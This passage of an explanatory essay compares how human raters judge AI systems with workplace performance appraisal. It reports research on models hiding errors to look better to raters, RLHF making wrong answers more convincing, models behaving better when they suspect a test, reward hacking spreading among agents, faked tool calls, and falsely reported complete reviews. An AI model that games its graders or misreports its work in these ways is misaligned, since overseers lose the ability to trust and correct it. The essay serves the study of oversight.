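The last two rows produce the same log, so the rater has to guess between them.

### From the log to the training signal

In the model, each row is a trajectory, and the log is the rater's observation of it. The rater's belief assigns a probability to each trajectory that could have produced the log. Suppose the log shows only that the drivers were installed, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that it omits a failure. The expected value of this log is then 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

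The rater compares two logs and tends to pick the one with the higher expected value. If the expected values differ by *d*, the probability of picking the higher-valued log is 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where β measures how consistently the rater chooses. With a β of 1, the rater prefers the quiet log to a log with a visible failure 88% of the time. A rater who could see both trajectories would prefer the hidden failure to the visible one only 27% of the time.

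Standard RLHF then trains the reward model on these choices as if the rater had seen the whole trajectory, so the hidden failure gets a score of −2 instead of −5. Lang and colleagues call this score G_obs, the value a rater would expect after seeing the observation, and call the true value G. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model recovers G_obs for every trajectory, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

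Training pushes the system towards the policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the highest J_obs, the average of G_obs, but the developers wanted the policy with the highest J, the average of G. The resulting system does whatever looks best to the rater, which is the best work only when the same policy has both the highest J_obs and the highest J. Lang and colleagues show that the problem also affects direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on people's choices without a separate reward model.

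### Two ways to look better

The difference between G_obs and G is the overestimation error when G_obs is higher and the underestimation error when it is lower. The next table gives the average of each error for each policy, assuming that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that the rater's suspicion of a quiet log is still 50%.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True value, J | How it looks, J_obs | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
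|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

Training would select the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another if it looks better and has a higher average overestimation error.

A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than another policy but does worse work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. A student who spends the whole hour on last week's work leaves the adviser better informed but has no plan.

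Their central result, Theorem 4.5, concerns cases where training goes wrong. It assumes that observations are deterministic (a given trajectory always produces the same observation), which ensures that the comparisons reveal G_obs. If training finds a policy that looks as good as any policy can but is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is truly the best but does not look it.

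The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J, the gap between how good the policy looks and how good it is. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its gap must be larger. It must therefore have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation is deceptive inflation here because the policy also looks better, and lower underestimation is overjustification because the policy is also worse.

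Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate this as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if raters overrate it, relative to the best policy, by at least as much as the true value it loses. Here, hiding errors loses half a point of true value but increases the raters' error in the policy's favour by 1.5 points.

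The theorem classifies failures but does not predict how often they occur. If the policy that looks best on partial views is also the best policy, training on those views does no harm. An overestimated policy is not always a bad one, since Lang and colleagues construct cases in which evaluators overestimate the best policy.

### How suspicious does a rater have to be?

Hiding errors changes the log only when the installation fails. If the rater's suspicion of a quiet log is *h*, a hidden failure scores 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) and a visible one scores −4. A hidden failure therefore scores lower than a visible one when *h* is above 5/(5 + *r*).

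When *r* is 1, the rater must be more than 83% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure. The threshold falls as the rater's dislike of hidden failures grows, to 50% when *r* is 5 and 25% when *r* is 15. In simulated training with various penalties and levels of suspicion, the system switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the thresholds given by the formula.

A more suspicious rater also penalises a system that had good reason to stop. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. With an *r* of 1, stopping is worth 1 point, while a normal attempt is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater with 90% suspicion values the quiet log at −4.4, so training favours the normal attempt. This is overjustification, because the attempt will probably fail but proves that the system is hiding nothing.

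Less suspicion would not help either. Whenever CUDA has any chance of working, an attempt with hidden errors looks better than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one leaves a much better log. Stopping is best when the chance of success is below one in three, but training would not teach the system to stop, whatever the level of suspicion.

A second example concerns needlessly long logs. The system installs the programming language Python, worth 1 point, and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, worth 5. A visible failure subtracts 1 point. The default setting logs only errors, so a quiet log could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the system never tried. A verbose log would prove that the installation succeeded, but the rater dislikes reading it, which subtracts *r* points. The table again uses an *r* of 1 and a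 50% chance of success. Trust is the probability the rater assigns to success after seeing a quiet log.

| Policy after installing Python | True value | How it looks with 10% trust | How it looks with 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy, default log | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stop | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Training selects verbose logs when trust is below (*p*(6 − *r*) − 1)/5, where *p* is the chance of success. This threshold is 30% here. Above it, training selects stopping, and the system gets credit for work it never did. Simulated training matched this threshold in all but four cases. The default log is the best choice, but training never selects it, because stopping always produces the quiet log and never risks a visible failure.

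Stopping under 90% trust counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification by Lang and colleagues' definitions. The name "overjustification" fits poorly because the system has justified nothing. The definition is still met because the rater slightly underestimated the default policy's quiet successes, and a system that stops has no successes to underestimate.

In these examples the rater can't fix the problem by adjusting a belief about quiet logs. Lang and colleagues also describe a case where no rule for choosing between observations would work. Two results look identical, but the action that leads to the better one occasionally produces a third result that looks different. If raters favour the shared appearance, training selects the action that always produces it, and that action leads to the worse of the two results. If raters don't favour it, training selects the third result.

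A rater who knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would not have this problem, and J_obs would equal J even if the rater saw nothing. But the model keeps the rater's beliefs fixed while the system changes. In the CUDA example, a suspicion of 50% is correct for a system that stops as often as it hides a failure. Once training teaches the system to hide every failure and never stop, there is a failure behind every quiet log, so the correct suspicion is 100%. Developers who collect new ratings during training may do better if the raters sometimes learn what happened behind earlier logs.

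### Correcting for what the rater believed

If the developers knew exactly what the rater believes after reading each log, they could look for the true values that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the observed choices. Theorem 5.2 in Lang and colleagues' paper describes when this works.

The rater's choices cannot distinguish two sets of values if, for every possible observation, the difference between them averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. In the theorem, the set of such differences is called the ambiguity and written ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**. **B** is the matrix of the rater's beliefs, and its kernel contains every difference in the trajectories' values that averages to zero. The image of **Γ** contains the differences that are possible when a trajectory's value is the sum of the values of its states. If zero is the only difference in both, the choices determine the true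 values up to a constant.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages, and it is worth 10 points in both cases. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, developers can infer from the rater's choices only that the two values average 10. Values of 30 for a success with suppression and −10 for one without would produce the same choices. A system trained on those values would suppress error messages, even though the developers had modelled the rater perfectly.

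The NumPy example is unambiguous because the unclear log can be interpreted using the clear ones. Doing nothing is worth 0. Trying NumPy without Python always fails visibly and is worth −1, while installing Python and then failing visibly at NumPy is worth 0, so Python alone must be worth 1. If the rater's trust is 90% and the quiet log has an expected value of 5.5, a quiet success must be worth 6, since 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5.

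Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. They gave the learning algorithm the exact probability of every choice, so it had no shortage of data.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a quiet log | Standard training chose | Training that modelled beliefs chose | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
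| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Attempt, show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Verbose log | Default log | Default log |

Standard training failed in all four cases, while modelling the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. Modelling those beliefs failed in the first case because of the ambiguity about suppressed errors. The second case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore guaranteed success only in the two NumPy cases.

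Developers would never know a real person's beliefs this precisely. Theorem 5.4 shows that, when there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only limited errors in the inferred values. But the correction can make results worse if ambiguity remains. In one of the paper's examples, some of the values that fit the ratings lead to worse policies than standard training does.

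### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people who rate a long task think about features of the work, such as whether a piece of code is valid or contains a security vulnerability. No rater has a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events. In this model, the true value of the work is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater cares about it. The rating is the same sum, taken over the features the rater believes are present.

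Suppose valid code is worth 5 points and a vulnerability subtracts 20. A rater misses the vulnerability in a valid program and gives it 5. An algorithm that assumes the rater saw everything would infer that vulnerabilities are worth zero points, while one that accounts for what the rater believed would infer nothing about their value from this rating. If raters never notice vulnerabilities, any point value for them fits the ratings, including a positive one.

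Suppose the rater then notices a vulnerability in another valid program and rates it −15. The algorithm that accounts for the rater's beliefs can infer that a vulnerability lowers a program's score by 20 points, even though the first rating is still wrong. The other algorithm would average the ratings of 5 and −15 to −5, because the two programs have the same features, and estimate the reduction at only 10 points.

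Raters can therefore miss some faults, as long as they catch each kind at least some of the time. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ambiguity disappears. A sufficient condition is that the features raters believe they see, across all observations, can be combined to reproduce the features of any possible trajectory. This condition is much weaker than requiring raters to see all the work, but using it requires knowing what they thought they saw.

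Lang and Forré also show that developers don't need to model the rater's exact concepts. They can use a richer model if it is complete and can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the exact one could. Lang and Forré suggest building it from the internal representations of two copies of a capable AI model. One copy would read the full trajectory, and the other would read only what the rater saw, with an instruction to think like a typical human evaluator so that it would ideally have the same blind spots. They call this imitation of the rater the most speculative part of their proposal, and they did not test it.

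Ratings also depend on what raters expect the system to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a rater who prefers the faster of two routes because they assume the trained system will follow it perfectly. If the system is less capable than that, the slower route would have been the better choice. The paper also reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed their preferences.

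Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a different case, in which the learning algorithm has the partial view and infers the rest from an imperfect model of the world. More human comparisons shrink one part of their bound on the error in the learned values, but do not remove the part that comes from the imperfect model. Similarly, hiring more raters probably can't make up for a faulty model of the raters' beliefs.

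### Asking the system, or setting another to watch it

Lang and colleagues suggest that raters could ask the system about work they did not see. Honest answers would give them a nearly complete view, but the answers are also behaviour that someone has to rate.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training method can guarantee an honest system if its feedback depends only on the system's behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system reports what it believes, but another system might report whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. Both give the same answers as long as the evaluators are right, so the feedback can't favour the honest one. They differ later, on questions the evaluators would get wrong. The theorem does not imply that dishonest systems are likely, and it does not rule out methods that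 examine a system's internal workings.

Modeling the rater's beliefs would require developers to specify them by hand, which is impractical for open-ended tasks, so Li and colleagues train a second AI model, the monitor, to read the whole trajectory and point out deception. A third model, the verifier, checks each accusation. The monitor gains a point for a correct accusation and loses one for a false accusation or for missing deception. When the verifier confirms deception, the first system loses λ points.

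They prove that if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty is larger than what the system gains from raters' errors, every equilibrium has an honest system and an accurate monitor. In the first CUDA example, the gain was 1.5 points and half of all attempts ended in a hidden failure, so a penalty λ above 3 would be enough. The guarantee can also hold with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's average score is always off by less than half a point and the penalties are large enough.

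In tests on small language models, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26.0% more than the best alternative, and it still worked when the monitor was weaker than the system it watched. But it requires a complete record of the trajectory, so it can help raters who lack the time to read the record but would not help if the record omitted part of the work.

### How far does the comparison with employees go?

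The trained system and the employee who manages impressions have the same incentive to improve what the evaluator sees. Either can do this by hiding a failure, documenting a success at needless length or, as in the multitask model, neglecting work that nobody checks. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a further similarity, in which an AI assistant reduces the information a person gets about the state of the world.

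However, Lang and colleagues' rater is simpler than a supervisor. It doesn't like or dislike the system, has no reason to be lenient and calculates expected values correctly. The mathematics therefore applies to Kate's incentive to hide a late x-ray but not to her compliments about the rota. Lang and colleagues regard their assumptions as optimistic, because missing information causes the failures even without halo error or flattery. Real raters would probably make other mistakes too.

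An employee who hides a failure usually knows what the supervisor can see and means to exploit it, but an AI system can learn to hide failures without any such intention. If it suppresses an error message in a few early attempts and those attempts get better scores, training makes suppression more likely, even if the system has no representation of the rater. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that requires only that a system regularly causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

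Training also selects behaviour over far more trials than a person has in a career. Suppose a system hides 1% of its errors, and each round of training raises the odds of hiding by 10%. After 30 rounds, the number of annual appraisals an employee might have in a career, it hides 15% of them. After 100 rounds it hides 99%. Real training is less regular, but a reward model can score vast numbers of attempts that no person sees, so a small error in the ratings has many chances to affect the system's behaviour.

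Most employees also have reasons to do unseen work properly, such as pride or concern for patients. In the model, the system's only aim is J_obs, and training continues until it finds the policy that looks best. Real training stops earlier and starts from a system that already has tendencies, some of them good. The theorem describes the policy that training pushes toward, and an actual system may be close to that policy or far from it.

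Some systems may become more like the calculating employee as training continues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late version of a model from the same reinforcement learning run. The researchers gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. These beliefs made little difference to how often the early version broke an explicit promise or falsified a log. They affected the late version much more, and it broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Training can begin to reward concealment without any intent, but a system that has learned to act on its beliefs about the grader could also conceal things where no rating has ever rewarded concealment.

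## What do human raters of AI systems miss in practice?

The rater in Lang and colleagues' model calculates expected values correctly and never gets tired. Real raters often work by the hour for data companies and may know little about the system they rate. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) follows Katya, a writer who lost her marketing work to ChatGPT and then took jobs with Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers.

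On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer, but nobody told her what the project was for or whose system she was training. Work stopped after two days. On her next project, she judged a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and for how well it followed instructions. She started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

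Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the better-paid raters as a mix of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job in the evenings and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The median rate in the adverts collected by AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* was $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, and the typical range was $35 to $150. Rates differ widely even for similar work. According to *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the same job board, the best-paying platform's advertised rates for US residents are typically more than four times those of the worst-paying one.

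Advertised rates are a poor guide to earnings when a project can end without notice. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, describes low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes similar conditions. A rater who joins a project for a few days has only the instructions and what is on the screen, while a supervisor has a year to learn what an employee's job requires.

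### A day's work in ten minutes

Some raters compare two final answers, others read a summary of what the system did, and a few go through the full log. The choice matters little for a short chatbot reply, which a rater can read in a minute. But AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A rater who gets ten minutes to judge work that would take a specialist eight hours has 2% of the specialist's time.

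That can be enough if the work is easy to check. Developers can automatically test whether a program runs, for example. But as 凤凰网 points out, no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or advertising copy is good, which is why AI companies pay professionals like Katya to write criteria. These tasks need the most human judgement and take the longest to judge properly.

Reading everything is rarely affordable. A log of a million tokens contains roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At $50 an hour, that costs $2,500, compared with about $8 for a ten-minute judgement. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that human review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more code.

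Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. One person reading those 9.2 million at a minute each, for 1,800 hours a year, would need about 85 years.

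Raters who see only the result can miss faults however carefully they look. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes an experiment by Wang and Wang in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only its visible output. The agent never completed a full task successfully. Several different faults in the code could produce the same visible problem, so the people giving feedback could not identify the cause. This is thin observation, as with the identical logs in the CUDA example, although these people were guiding the agent rather than scoring it.

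### Confident answers and factual errors

Raters also miss errors in short answers that they can see in full. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check 900 texts, mostly by AI systems, for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so training a system on these scores would only weakly reward factual accuracy.

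They also showed some answers next to the wrong question. This changed only the answers' relevance, and raters had instructions to judge facts regardless of the question. The raters still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. These extra reports are good evidence of halo error in the full sense of the term, whereas Thorndike could only argue that his officers' ratings were implausibly even.

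In a second experiment, hidden instructions made AI systems answer either assertively or cautiously. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in all styles, but more in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. This resembles the salient-dimension model of halo, with assertiveness as the striking quality. The researchers acknowledge that their annotations were not strictly unbiased.

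Perceived assertiveness correlated at .68 with overall quality scores. Training on such scores could therefore make a system sound surer without making it more accurate. Consistent with this, Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality. But the two models differed in other ways, so the training may not explain the difference in assertiveness.

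### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of training by comparing the same models before and after it. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Both models were small even for the time.

Collecting fresh human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the questions, they trained one reward model on careful judgements people had made without a time limit, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers. For the programs, they first watched people check code. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

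Evaluators then judged the work of the original and trained models under a time limit, without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes for each answer. For the programs, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The last column of the table covers only problems that both models got wrong.

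| Task and training signal | Rise in evaluators' approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' work was hardly more correct, but evaluators approved of it more often. In the first row, they were wrong 58.5% of the time about a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, because the evaluators earned more for correct judgements, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when the work came from the trained model.

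The original question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence, including statistics, was more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, its program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

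Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the work was really correct. Those models improved at the work and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem, rather than training in general.

The programming result closely matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, because the reward covered only two simple tests. Impression management is a looser comparison, because the trained models did what a skilled self-promoter does, but the experiment doesn't show that they aimed to influence anyone.

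Comparing evaluators' verdicts with each other would have revealed little of this, because the evaluators shared some of their mistakes, as the four technicians' supervisors did. On the programs, two evaluators' verdicts correlated at .63 with each other but at only .49 with whether the program worked.

### Checking an AI's suggestions

To save time, many companies have an AI system label data first and then ask people to correct the labels. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly found in it, and the worker decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

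The workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as wrong digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to recognise. The whole table and a summary of the rules were on the screen, so seeing too little of the work can't explain these failures. They resemble the problem that frame-of-reference training addresses, in which the rater sees the evidence but applies the wrong standard.

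Beck and colleagues had also measured some of the workers' attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This pattern resembles the finding that supervisors give higher ratings to employees they like. The similarity is only an analogy, because these workers had an opinion of AI in general but no relationship with the system that supposedly made the suggestions.

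Another result counts against a simple halo explanation. Half the workers first saw three correct suggestions and half saw three wrong ones, but this made no clear difference to how they judged the remaining seven. In the older experiments on false feedback, by contrast, what people were told about a group's performance strongly affected what they reported. The workers may have judged each table separately, or they may have arrived with opinions of AI that three examples could not change.

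Some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others did, so they let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was about the same. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference either. It was only £0.75, and most workers could not win it. A larger reward for every correct answer might have a different effect, but it cannot help workers who do not know the reporting rules.

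### Reviewing an agent's work

People often miss an agent's errors even when they have a log that should let them check more than the final answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for three tasks at once, so they had to divide their attention, like Favero and Ilgen's students with their paperwork.

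Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and ten of 12 attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items in the basket when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the relevant section. A log lists what an agent did, so readers have to notice missing steps themselves.

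In a second study, another 12 people judged whether the agent's answers were correct after it had finished. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying the process looked reasonable. This resembles the weak form of halo, in which a general impression fills in details the rater has not checked. The comparison is only an analogy, because the study did not measure whether that impression also affected judgements of other parts of the work. A third study tried a new display, which helped people find errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

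These samples are small, but other recent work is consistent with their findings. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that developers rarely watch coding agents live and mostly review the work afterwards. In their own experiment, 20 regular agent users reviewed completed tasks containing errors, some of which were impossible to identify from the final output alone.

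People may also decide not to check the work. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 63 users of a system for literature reviews that requires them to confirm its work at set points. After a short session, 22 of them expressed high trust in AI summaries they had not checked further. The paper suggests that fluent, well-organised output may make users feel less need to check, which would be another effect of a good general impression. However, the users reported their trust in a questionnaire, and the data can't show what caused it.

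A convincing account can mislead even someone who is looking for cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. An automatic grader marked some attempts as cheating, but peralice skimmed what the model had written about them and at first suspected that the grader was faulty. Looking more closely, peralice found that the numbers in the model's code differed from those it had reported. Of all these findings, this comes closest to deceptive impression management in the workplace, because the model gave a false account that made its work look better. It is still unclear whether the model represented the reader as someone to persuade.

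### Systems that suspect a test

The work that raters see may also differ from the rest of what a system does. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, and that models now often suspect they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, ratings from tests will overestimate how well it behaves elsewhere.

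A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another forum post, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a significant choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5 was 32%. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

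peralice's tests provide a rough estimate for one task. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Someone who saw only the attempts with the added line would underestimate Fable 5.2's usual rate almost fivefold. These were quick experiments, by peralice's own account, and the added line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well.

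The closest workplace parallel is the difference between typical and maximum performance. Klehe and Anderson's participants worked harder during the experimenter's visit, and a model may similarly follow rules more carefully when it detects signs of a test. The parallel is imperfect because the participants could see the experimenter, while a model has to infer from the task whether anyone is checking and may misclassify real work as a test.

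### Cheating that a check has accepted

When a supervisor misses one employee's shortcut, colleagues may notice that it worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents. The agents wrote programs to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that honest code would always fail. They could report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test.

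Some agents cheated without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who had no such message and an empty record of earlier work. The agents who cheated after getting the message resemble employees who learn what their supervisor checks and put their effort there.

Agents on each team shared a record of their code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. At those rates, one accepted cheat in a team of 16 would raise the expected number of cheats among the other 15 from fewer than one to about 14. An AI reviewer that read the code rejected nearly every cheat, which reduced cheating, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record.

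Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming task with one faulty test.

The original mistake in these experiments came from thin observation, since the automated check tested whether the code passed but not how. The spread of cheating among agents is closer to what psychologists call a descriptive norm, the tendency to do what others in a group do, and has no counterpart in the research on halo or impression management. Applying these results to human raters is an analogy, because the cheats were accepted by a test rather than a person. But if agents respond similarly to a person's approval, one rater's error could affect the work of many agents, whereas studies of appraisal usually treat each rating as affecting only the person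 rated.

Other agents may also see what the evaluator missed. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes 100 Google DeepMind agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread within 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating.

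## Which ways of seeing more of the work would help raters of AI systems?

Kate's night shifts left almost no record, but an AI system's work usually leaves one. Software can log every command the system runs and every result it gets, and developers can keep the log as long as they like. They can also start the same system on the same task repeatedly, which no head nurse can do with a shift. So what a rater misses often depends on what developers chose to record or display. In the CUDA example from Lang and colleagues, a rater could have caught the hidden failure if the log had shown the system's commands as well as their output.

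However, the log may be far too long to read. Training also pushes the system towards whatever earns a good rating, so a remedy that exposes one kind of fault may leave the system with others that the rater still can't see. The system may also interfere with the record. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test while trying to game the grader. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 logs.

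### Getting to know a model

Raters who have known an employee longer have usually seen more of the work, and that experience stays useful because an employee changes little from month to month. A model doesn't change at all until its developers change it, so raters can run it repeatedly instead of observing it for months.

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models up to five tasks each, such as reviewing a payment service's code or a set of mathematical proofs, and ran each model 20 times on each task. Claude Sonnet 5 opened at least part of every file it had to review in 25 of its 100 runs. It left files unread and said so in 13 runs, left them unread without mentioning it in 14, and wrongly reported a complete review in 48. A rater who saw only one run could have seen any of these behaviours. If a model does something in half of its runs, the standard error of the estimated rate is 11 percentage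 points with 20 independent runs and 5 percentage points with 100.

Developers can also change one condition and run the task again, whereas a hospital can't repeat one of Kate's mornings with an extra nurse on the ward. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to pass parts of the work to subagents (helper copies that report back) or forbade them to. Delegation generally led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

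Repeating a task doesn't show raters how a model behaves on other tasks, though, and the models' behaviour varied strongly between the five tasks. Long tasks are also so expensive that evaluators can afford few repetitions, according to *Transect*. Experience of one version may mislead a rater about the next, as the contrast between Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor in peralice's tests suggests. That experience goes out of date even faster during training, when the system changes continually.

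### A summary is a self-rating

A diary helps a supervisor remember work seen earlier in the year. An AI system's log does this better, because software records every step and doesn't select entries to fit a first impression. But raters who lack time to read the log often read a summary instead, which the system itself usually writes.

An AI system's summary of its own work is a self-rating. The ratee chooses which parts of the work to mention and says how well they went, and benefits if the reader believes the summary. Employees rate themselves higher than their supervisors do, and few employers let a self-rating determine someone's pay. A rater who sees only the system's summary comes close to letting a self-rating determine the system's score.

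In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, the files were short enough for every model to take in, but the models left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. They wrongly reported a complete review in 52.8% of these incomplete runs, did not mention the unread files in another 27.5%, and disclosed them in the remaining 19.6%.

The researchers planted faults in the files. The models reported a fault 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The next table compares the reports.

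| Type of run | Planted faults missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unread, wrongly reported a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unread, did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unread, admitted it | 76.8% |

The models that admitted a gap missed the most faults, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the other files. A rater comparing two summaries may still prefer the one that reports a complete review, and training would then discourage models from admitting gaps. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of misleading reports but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then rewarded models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

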